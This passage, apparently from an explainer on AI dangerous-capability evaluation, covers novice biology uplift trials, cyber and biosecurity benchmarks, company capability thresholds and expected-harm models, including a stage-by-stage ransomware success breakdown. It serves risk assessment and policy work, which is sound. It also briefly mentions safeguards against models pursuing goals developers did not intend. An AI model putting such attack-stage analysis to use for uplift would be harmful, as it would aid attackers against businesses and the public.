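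The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. Among regular attenders, the difference between the groups in success at growing cells was statistically significant, though the researchers used a one-sided test, which makes a positive result easier to reach. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. In an analysis designed after the main results, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

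At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the comparison group. This suggests that the models helped people get started, although the 21 results aren't independent, because the same people appear at successive steps.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and those in the AI group became less confident over the weeks that the models were useful. Four in ten of them never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so more practised users might have got more help from the same models.

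### What later work has found

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's conversations and laboratory notebooks and found that faulty plans contributed to the low completion rate, which had seemed to show that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. In the DNA task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, but only 12 finished. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having asked for the right materials, but many had asked for several items and then used the wrong ones, and a few chose the wrong method. In their last attempt, 31 of the 60 were following a plan that couldn't have worked.

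Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. The others might not have done as well with a correct plan, since people who plan carefully may also be better with their hands. Still, bad advice from the models clearly explains part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. In November they still described larger uplift as something future studies could find. Better advice on a past problem is a reason to expect larger uplift, but it can't replace a new trial with people.

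*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that, among 57 novices given computer-based tasks, those with AI models did better than those with the internet alone and better than some expert baselines. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), says the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the others, and concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

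But the ratio of 4.16 can't be compared directly with the laboratory trial's 1.42, because a ratio depends on how well people do without help. In the laboratory trial, 55.3% of the internet group grew cells successfully, so even a perfect assistant could have multiplied that rate by at most 1.8. A test with hard questions allows a much larger ratio because people answer fewer of them correctly without help.

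Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. "Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments," by Hall in *Scientific American*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but it helps less in the laboratory.

Trials will always lag behind new models. Four leading models came out while the novice trial was running. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, proposes a new trial about every six months, with benchmarks in between. The author sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, because the novice trial cost \$1.9 million, less than the \$2.9 million spent on the benchmark LAB-Bench. This schedule suits closed models, because their developers can tighten safeguards after a worrying result, but not open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

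### From a correct answer to a harm

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviews hundreds of papers in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), mainly to examine what biosecurity tests measure and how far their results are from an estimate of real-world risk. In the earlier *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), he called the two novice trials the most rigorous attempts yet to assess that risk empirically. SecureBio, one of the makers of the leading tests, calls it "an open question" in its *2025 in Review* how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk.

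Someone who wanted to cause an outbreak would need knowledge, a workable plan, hands-on skill and materials. Question-and-answer tests mostly measure knowledge, and the models' lead over experts on these tests is well established.

Planning is harder for AI models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test from the company Gamow Labs that is unrelated to LAB-Bench, gave agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked what experiment to run next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. Short hints improved the answers, which suggests that the models often had the knowledge but didn't apply it. The criteria came from what the laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. Raw results are also messier than exam questions. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced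 100 tasks based on raw data, because tests built from charts in published papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

Experts disagree about how much protection a lack of hands-on skill provides. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people lump together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The novice trial supports the point about basic techniques, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task the organisers had expected to be hard. But few people in either group completed the whole sequence of tasks, which was easier than a real project.

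The laboratory trial was easier than a real attack partly because the organisers supplied the laboratory and all the materials, whereas an attacker would have to obtain equipment and get past suppliers' checks. The organisers also set the tasks separately, so participants never had to make one product from beginning to end. No test of a model can measure how many people intend to do harm, which is one of the figures missing from estimates of expected harm in biology.

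An invented example shows why a large gain in knowledge can have a small effect. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of finding the right information, a 30% chance of planning correctly, a 40% chance of doing the work and a 50% chance of getting the materials. If all four are necessary and independent, the chance of success is

$$0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 2.4\%$$

A model that supplies perfect information raises this to 6%. If it also raises the chance of a correct plan to 90%, the total becomes 18%. A test of knowledge would not measure the second improvement.

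Forecasters also expect risk to rise by less than measured uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. This prediction is a judgement, and the same groups had overestimated completion rates in the original trial, forecasting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks.

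### Why a cyber score is closer to an attack

Tests can include much more of the path in cyberattack than in biology, because the target is a computer network, the tools are software and the model can use them without a person's help. The table shows which parts of the path each of three kinds of test includes.

| Part of the path | Biology questions | Laboratory trial | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|---|
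| Knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planning | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Carrying out the work | No | Yes, as separate harmless tasks | Yes |
| Obtaining tools and materials | No | No, the organisers supply them | Mostly, since the tools are software |
| Active defenders | No | No | Not in AISI's tests |
| Intent and damage | No | No | No |

A report might give 65% for biology, based on test questions, and 60% for cyber, based on attacks on a simulated network. The biology score is higher, but answering questions is much further from carrying out a real attack than attacking a simulated network is. Neither score measures the damage an attack would do, so the comparison doesn't show that cyber is the greater danger.

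An analyst also cannot correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed number of points from every biology score, because the gap between a biology test and a real project changes as technology changes. When Liu and colleagues had an older model, o4-mini-high, write instructions for a laboratory robot, all three attempts assembled the DNA correctly, although a person still set up the robot and passed error messages back to the model. As robots take over more of the handling, the same score on a question test could indicate a greater danger. A similar change has already happened in hacking, where agents now solve the challenges on which chatbots gave RAND's novices no significant uplift.

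A table with both scores can still be useful if it shows which parts of the path each test covers and doesn't sort the domains by score. An entry such as "Better than every expert tested at virology questions, not yet tested with novices in a laboratory" is much harder to misread than "52%".

### Combining biology scores along a pathway

Within biology, a set of tests can cover more of the path to harm. Liu and colleagues list seven principles for designing such tests, including that models should work as agents with tools and that scoring should be objective. They also argue that tasks should correspond to steps on that path, so that evaluators can use the scores together to estimate a model's chance of completing it.

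If every step is necessary, their scores should be multiplied rather than averaged. The table applies both methods to two models' published ABC-Bench scores.

| Model | DNA design | Screening | Robot | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Gemini's average is about 1.4 times Kimi's, while its product is three times as large. But the products aren't yet real chances of success. The benchmark gives partial credit, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean a model succeeds three times out of four. The first two tasks overlap, so multiplying their scores counts some of the same work twice. Each task also starts afresh, whereas in a real project an early mistake would carry over. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the three tasks leave out many steps.

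GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the screening task, so it has no score on it. Counting the refusals as zero would make the product of its scores zero, which would reflect its safeguards rather than its ability.

If researchers solved these problems, they could estimate the probability of completing a stated path. This probability, unlike an index value, could be compared with the probability of completing a whole cyberattack, but the comparison would not measure harm.

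### What a report must disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Its checklist covers a test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, the human baseline and the interpretation. Several of these items are necessary for any comparison of two scores, because readers need to know how the testers produced each one.

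| Detail in the report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and active safeguards | A reader may mistake a refusal for inability |
| Number and type of questions, and scoring method | Two versions of a test may differ in difficulty |
| Tools, prompts and other ways of drawing out ability | A difference in effort may look like a difference between models |
| Number of runs and margin of uncertainty | A lucky result may look like a real lead |
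| Who the human experts were and how they took the test | "Above expert level" may mean very little |

According to OpenAI's o3 report, the company turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may have improved the test, but scores on the new version can't be compared with scores on the original.

How refusals are scored can also determine which model leads. On SecureBio's pathogen test, GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.5's 64.7% when counting only the questions it answered. But GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions, so it could have scored at most 65% if refusals counted as wrong answers.

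SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's virology score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3. The margin plausibly reflects variation between repeated runs on the same 322 questions. A different set of 322 questions could easily shift the score by several points, so a reported margin needs an explanation of what it covers.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard assesses reporting, not the quality of the test, so a report could meet every requirement even if the test it describes measures danger poorly. They recommend that developers show any details that could help an attacker to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and publish its statement. They think the standard could be extended to cyber fairly easily, which would let readers compare how tests in the two domains were run.

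Developers following the checklist also state which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. For years, a biology score below the expert level helped rule out such an ability. Models now score above the experts, so the same tests can no longer rule it out, and the novice trial shows that a high score isn't enough to rule it in.

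## Company thresholds and expected harm

AI companies have to decide how closely to guard a new model even when its test results are hard to interpret. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a policy with *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection. Some labels, such as OpenAI's "High", appear in several domains, so readers may assume they represent equal risk. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to translate the thresholds into expected harm, which is in principle comparable across domains. They produced a rough figure for cyberattack and none for biology, and used a different kind of measure for AI that speeds up AI research.

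### The thresholds now in force

| Company and level | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process unaided | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
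| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use them | None |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop them | None |

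OpenAI's levels come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May, OpenAI (2026) called that document the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April, and the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8.

Anthropic's policy once listed cyberattack as an ability that could pose serious risks, but left the threshold undecided. The company dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has not restored it in the four updates since. The policy concerns the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) finds the omission odd but understands the argument that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough.

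In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in some of their attempts. OpenAI classed its model as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview succeeded more often, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Anthropic can still take precautions against cyberattacks, but outsiders can't check them against a published threshold.

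### Is "High" equally risky in biology and cyber?

OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns who could create a threat, while its High threshold in cyber concerns how easily attacks could be scaled up. Neither definition specifies how many people would try or how much damage they would do. A model that is High in biology might make a terrible event slightly more likely, while one that is High in cyber might add thousands of ordinary crimes. Critical is clearly above High within a domain, but a label shared across domains mostly indicates that similar precautions are needed, as with Shanghai AI Lab's zones.

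The precautions also differ by category. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, only the cyber category has a threshold that triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

A label can also reflect uncertainty about a model's abilities. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it met the threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security rules. This was a reasonable response to uncertainty, but two domains could receive the same label even if the model's abilities had been demonstrated in one and only not ruled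 out in the other.

Google DeepMind comes closest to a common standard because it uses the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" for biology, cyber and manipulation. It measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. But it gives no figure for "severe", and the phrase could mean either a higher chance of a severe event or a severe increase in expected harm. A model that creates a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a \$100 billion disaster makes a severe event more likely, but adds only \$100,000 a year to expected harm. The April version added a lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Cyber has no such level, so two models that could do equal damage might be treated differently.

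Verbal risk ratings have the same problem. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the risk "low" for both misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. The shared rating doesn't mean the two risks are equal.

Changes in wording can also move a model across a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. As Anterola and colleagues recount, Anthropic acknowledged in April that many models already met this wording, read literally. In May it narrowed the threshold to models that could replace scarce specialists, so the same model could have been above the threshold in April and below it in June.

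### How an expected-harm calculation works

For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the attempts per year, $N$, by the chance that an attempt succeeds, $P$, and the harm per success, $h$. They do this with and without AI and take the difference. In slightly simplified notation, the total is

$$\Delta H = s \sum_j \left(N_j P_j h_j - N_{0,j} P_{0,j} h_{0,j}\right)$$

where $j$ stands for a type of attack and a subscript 0 marks the figures without AI. The multiplier $s$ depends on who can use the model. It is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public online service, higher for one that anyone can download, and lower for one that only approved customers can use.

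An invented example, with $s$ equal to 1, shows how the calculation could compare two domains.

| | Cyberattack | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Chance of success without AI | 2% | 0.1% |
| Chance of success with AI | 3% | 0.2% |
| Extra successes a year | 100 | 0.0005 |
| Harm per success | \$200,000 | \$100 billion |
| Added expected harm a year | \$20 million | \$50 million |

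Biology is the greater danger in expected harm, even though AI adds 100 successful cyberattacks a year and only one successful biological attack every 2,000 years. If the chance of a biological attack succeeding rose only to 0.11%, one-tenth of the increase assumed here, the expected harm AI adds in biology would fall to \$5 million and cyber would be the greater danger.

No feasible trial could distinguish these two biological cases. Researchers would need roughly 23,000 people in each group to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% with the usual statistical power, and about 1.6 million per group to distinguish 0.1% from 0.11%. The largest laboratory trial so far had 153 people in total. The ranking of the two domains therefore depends on a number that someone has to estimate by judgement.

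The example also assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts. If biological attempts doubled to one a year while the chance of success rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, the added harm would be \$150 million instead of \$50 million.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

Anterola and colleagues build on Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, who adapted methods from fields such as nuclear power. Their procedure has six steps:

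1. Choose representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage.
3. Estimate these figures for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how the figures would change if a model reached a particular score.
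6. Combine the estimates in a simulation to get a range for the total harm.

The fifth step connects a test to a harm. Experts might estimate, for example, that a model with a certain score would raise an attacker's chance of getting into a network from 30% to 40%. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range, and the group uses a structured process to compare and revise their judgements. Because few people know both AI and a particular type of attack, Murray and colleagues also explore using language models to make estimates, after checking the models' answers against those of human experts.

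Barrett and colleagues applied the method in a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), with nine models of cyberattack that include phishing, data theft and ransomware. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) For one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, Anterola and colleagues quote the chance of success at each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded:

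$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.70 \times 0.65 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \times 0.80 \approx 8.4\%$$

The factors cover getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher access rights, moving to other machines, collecting data, getting the data out and profiting from the attack. If AI raised the chance of moving to other machines from 65% to 80%, the overall chance would rise to 10.3%. The calculation also shows which stages hold attackers back most, which helps in planning defences even if the exact figures are wrong.

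The links between scores and probabilities are weak, however. Barrett and colleagues relied on only two benchmarks, CyBench and BountyBench, for nine kinds of attack. Anterola and colleagues rejected CyBench as an indicator because leading AI models now score about 93% on it, and note that BountyBench covers only one phase of an attack. Only one of the nine risk models, the one for ransomware against smaller businesses, has estimates of AI's effect from a panel of human experts.

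The simulation in the last step can show how uncertain the total is, but it can't correct bad estimates. Suppose the estimates of attempts, the rise in success and harm per success could each be ten times too high or too low. If these errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 54 in either direction ($10^{\sqrt{3}}$). The estimate of \$50 million for biology in the invented example would then range from about \$1 million to \$2.7 billion, which includes the \$20 million for cyber.

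### The cyber estimate

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI does about \$500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval from \$100 billion to \$1 trillion. They take this from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined surveys of British and American victims with figures on security spending. The total includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen trade secrets and damage to reputations. Victims reported only \$16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which is best read as a lower bound.

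They divided the \$500 billion among ten types of attack, choosing attempts, success rates and damages that add up to the total. Then they estimated what would happen if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. For ransomware against large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of them successful, at \$4 million each. AI adds 10% more attempts, and 60% of those succeed:

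$$5{,}000 \times 0.60 \times \$4 \text{ million} = \$12 \text{ billion}$$

The addition totals \$67.9 billion a year across all ten attack types. Anterola and colleagues describe the allocation among attack types, the success rates and the multipliers for release as their own priors, starting guesses that better evidence should replace.

The 60% is the share of attempts in which Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, where nobody was defending the network. Multiplying the probabilities for the stages of an attack gives 8.4% for what should be the same quantity. Anterola and colleagues point out this conflict but do not resolve it. Using 8.4% would reduce the total to about \$52 billion.

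The calculation also counts only the attempts that AI adds. If existing ransomware attackers used the same model and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, the figure for this type of attack would increase from \$12 billion to \$32 billion. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out everything AI does for defenders. That omission matters most for phishing, business email fraud and other common attacks, where defensive AI is probably most mature.

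Those common attacks contribute \$49.65 billion, or 73% of the total, and that amount doesn't depend on the network test. In this calculation, a model that never completed The Last Ones would still add \$49.9 billion. Raising the completion rate from zero to six in ten increases the total by only 36%, so most of the estimated harm has little to do with the ability the test measures.

### Who can use the model

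How a developer releases a model has a much larger effect on the estimate.

| Who can use the model | Added harm a year | Range as the baseline varies |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | \$135.8 billion | \$27.2 to \$271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through a public service | \$67.9 billion | \$13.6 to \$135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | \$39.3 billion | \$7.9 to \$78.7 billion |
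| Approved customers only | \$0.32 billion | \$0.06 to \$0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under \$0.01 billion | Under \$0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with \$1 billion, an amount they take from SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. To get below that amount, a developer would have to cut misuse to about 1.5% of what it would be with open public access. The comparison is loose because the law's \$1 billion refers to damage from a single incident, while the estimates are yearly totals for mostly small crimes.

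The finding that open public access exceeds \$1 billion holds across the whole range of baselines, but it depends on guesses about how many attacks AI would add, such as a 20% increase in phishing. With the central baseline, the total would fall to \$1 billion only if every assumed increase were about 68 times too high, so the finding is fairly robust.

The result for approved customers is much less robust. Anterola and colleagues assumed that vetting would let through 0.1% of misuse by the least skilled attackers and 9% of misuse by states, which can pose as legitimate customers. If just over three times as much misuse got through as they assumed, the expected harm from this option would also exceed \$1 billion. An audit of how often fake customers get approved would therefore be more useful than a more precise benchmark score.

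They also propose a minimum cyber threshold that all companies could share, which doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed The Last Ones with a fixed harness and a limit of 100 million tokens. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't trigger the safeguards. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet this requirement. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Requiring the lower end to exceed a figure such as 5% would solve this, but someone would have to justify that figure.

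### Why biology gets no number

The same formula applies to biology, but Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to fill in its values. Investigators can compare estimates for cybercrime with records of break-ins and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no comparable record of how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate these figures, but nobody has the data to check the estimates.

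No existing biology test can serve the same purpose as The Last Ones in cyber, either. Anterola and colleagues wanted an indicator that still lets better models score higher, that other researchers have validated, and that covers the whole path from an idea to an attack. The closest candidates are Anthropic's trials, in which experts write plans with and without a model. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as plans written without it. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the warning threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the ratios had no error margins, so the rise and the later dip could both be due to chance.

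The structure of the calculation is also uncertain. Multiplying one probability per stage assumes there is only one way to complete each stage, but an attacker may have several. If two independent routes each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 19%, so counting only one would understate the danger.

Anterola and colleagues therefore describe a biological threshold for future use. It would be met if, in at least a tenth of simulations, AI multiplied the chance of a successful attack by a preset factor, such as two, and the gain came from the practical stages that now hold attackers back. This ratio is easier to estimate than harm, but it can't be used to compare biological risk with cyber risk. In the invented example, doubling a 0.1% chance adds \$50 million a year in expected harm, while doubling a 0.01% chance adds \$5 million.

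### A separate rule for AI research

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues did not estimate harm, because there is no single route from faster research to damage and no precedent. Instead, they looked for a rule that would fit all three companies' thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates. Anthropic's involves doubling the rate of progress, and OpenAI's involves improvement at five times the 2024 rate for several months.

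If "several months" means three, and Anthropic's doubling lasts a year, the two thresholds amount to the same extra progress. Twice the normal rate for a year adds $(2-1)\times 1 = 1$ year of progress beyond the trend, and five times the normal rate for a quarter of a year adds $(5-1)\times 0.25 = 1$ year. The proposed common rule is progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

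On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI progress, the company's best models had improved by about 16.4 points a year during an earlier period. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the score rose 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier rate. That increase did not put Mythos Preview over the threshold. The ratio of the two rates is valid even though the index's zero and unit are arbitrary.

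However, the rule can miss a long acceleration. A year at four times the normal rate would add three years of progress, three times as much as either company's threshold implies, without reaching five times the normal rate. Anterola and colleagues intend the rule as a minimum that companies can exceed, but a company that met only the minimum would not have to act in that case.

Anthropic revised its own rule in July to require progress twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. The company said the threshold would not be crossed if AI merely offset other factors that were slowing progress. The revised rule is closer to the proposed common rule, which also requires an observed acceleration. But it measures the speed of progress, so it can't be ranked against dollars of cyber damage or deaths from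 a biological attack.

### Deaths and dollars

Cybercrime estimates are usually in dollars, but the main harm from a biological attack is deaths. The invented example put both in dollars by giving a successful biological attack a cost of \$100 billion. If such an attack killed 10,000 people and no other harm were counted, that would be \$10 million per death.

Government agencies use figures of this kind, called the *value of a statistical life*, to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. They are estimated from how people trade money for small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay \$100 to reduce their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay \$10 million to prevent one expected death. Anterola and colleagues point to the US Department of Transportation's guidance on these values as a way to compare cyber and biological harm, but they measure biological harm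 in casualties to avoid adding another number that people could dispute.

SB 53 treats harm as catastrophic if it involves either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in damage. For deaths alone, these thresholds imply an exchange rate of about \$20 million per death, though the legislators may never have intended to set one.

In the example, AI adds five expected deaths a year in biology and \$20 million of cyber damage. These harms are equal if each death is valued at \$4 million, so anyone who uses a higher value should rank biology first. With the tenfold smaller rise in biological success, the break-even value is \$40 million. Reporting deaths and dollars separately, along with the break-even value, lets readers decide how to value a death instead of accepting a value hidden in a total.

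The value people place on small risks to themselves may not suit a catastrophe. Losing 10,000 people in one city could destroy families, hospitals and trust in government in ways that 10,000 separate deaths across a country would not. An outbreak also causes illness, closed schools and lost income, and a cyberattack on a hospital can kill. An analyst has to decide which of these harms to count and whether to give the same weight to people in other countries and to future generations, and more data can't settle either question.

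### Why an average may not be enough

A guaranteed loss of \$50 million every year has the same expected harm as a yearly 1-in-2,000 chance of losing \$100 billion. Most governments could absorb the \$50 million, but the larger loss could overwhelm hospitals and emergency services. Someone who cares most about avoiding disasters could rank biology first even if its expected harm were lower.

Murray and colleagues' method can estimate the probability that annual damage exceeds a given amount, as well as the average. In the invented example, the yearly chance that AI adds at least \$1 billion of harm through biology is 0.05%, or 0.005% with the smaller rise. For cyber to add that much, 5,000 extra attacks would have to succeed instead of the expected 100, which is practically impossible if attacks succeed or fail independently. Biology therefore ranks first on this measure in both cases, even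 though cyber has the higher average in one of them. The assumption of independence matters, though, because a single flaw in widely used software could expose thousands of companies at once.

US aviation regulators use a limit of this kind. Murray and colleagues explain that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. A good record on minor faults can't compensate for exceeding the limit.

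The average is also unstable when the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose 99 of every 100 successful biological attacks would cost \$100 billion and the other would cost \$10 trillion. The average cost per success would be about \$199 billion, nearly twice the typical cost. Analysts who left out the rarest case would underestimate the average by about half, and they could not detect the error from historical records.

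### Are rough numbers worth having?

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers let people compare AI risks with each other and with better-understood risks in other industries. Regulators can also enforce a numerical limit more easily than a word such as "severe". If two experts disagree about the total harm, they can trace the disagreement to attempts, success rates or damage, and collect evidence on that point. Evidence can also show that a numerical prediction is wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none occurs, its makers know they have to revise it.

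Smaller predicted rises are harder to check. The \$67.9 billion in the cyber estimate is about 14% of the assumed baseline, and that baseline could be anywhere between \$100 billion and \$1 trillion. Researchers might therefore be unable to tell whether the predicted increase had happened. For biology, decades without an attack would be consistent with almost any estimate in the invented example.

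Numbers can also make guesses look more reliable than they are. A reader who sees "\$67.9 billion" may not learn that most of it comes from assumed increases in common crime. A company that wants to release a model could choose favourable assumptions about vetting to get an estimate just below the limit. Verbal ratings can be abused too, but readers are unlikely to mistake "High" for a measurement.

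Rough numbers seem worth having when the conclusion would hold even if they were far off. The cyber estimate is good enough to support the claim that limiting who can use a very capable model matters more than small differences in its benchmark score, since release conditions change the result several hundredfold and success on The Last Ones changes it by about a third. The estimates can't support a ranking of biology against cyber, because a tenfold change in one unmeasurable probability is enough to reverse it. A developer can still use the calculation to find out which unknown matters most to that comparison, but shouldn't use the total to decide which domain needs less protection.

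## Judging a new model against one already released

A developer that can't estimate how much harm a new model might do can still ask whether it is more dangerous than a *reference model*, an older model that someone has already judged acceptable. This is one of the less demanding uses of a benchmark because the comparison stays within one risk domain and, in its simplest form, uses only the order of two scores. But whether the new model is acceptable also depends on safeguards, access and the original decision, which the scores don't cover.

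### Five versions of the comparison

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how the Forum's members compare a new model with an already released reference model, a method it calls *relative capability assessment*. A new model can pass if it is less capable than a model that was safe even without safeguards, or if it is similar in capability to a model that particular safeguards made safe and is given similar safeguards. A modest improvement over the reference model may be acceptable if both are far from a dangerous level of capability. Closer to that level, even a small improvement can call for a fuller assessment, such as a simulation of much of an attack.

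Under the EU Code of Practice, this comparison can reduce a developer's duties. According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign the Code must have independent evaluators test their models, unless they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Similarity depends on benchmark results and other characteristics, such as architecture. Developers seldom know these details about a competitor's model, so they will usually compare a new model with one of their own. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that developers of "similarly safe or safer" models need not publish summaries of their safety reports.

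*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the Code, gives the example of a developer that trains Anthropic's large, medium and small models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) at the same time. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it has a good case for treating Sonnet as similarly safe.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause on *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards in that capability area. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.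 Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The clause may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical levels. OpenAI was still using the framework on September 1, when it classed Astra as its first model with Critical cyber abilities.

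METR's sample policy for developers whose models are behind the most capable ones bases the amount of testing a model needs on how far behind it is. METR considers low-cost tests suitable while a developer's models are substantially behind "cutting-edge AI models or any hazardous AI models", and the policy requires more thorough measures once they no longer are. METR's *Published company policies* describes its sample policies as illustrations, not recommendations.

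The newest version, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), compares each open-weight release with existing tools and closed models to find out what it adds. A release that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only lighter measures. Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote the framework in November. Z.ai makes the open-weight GLM models, so it has a commercial interest in where these thresholds are set.

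### Why developers compare

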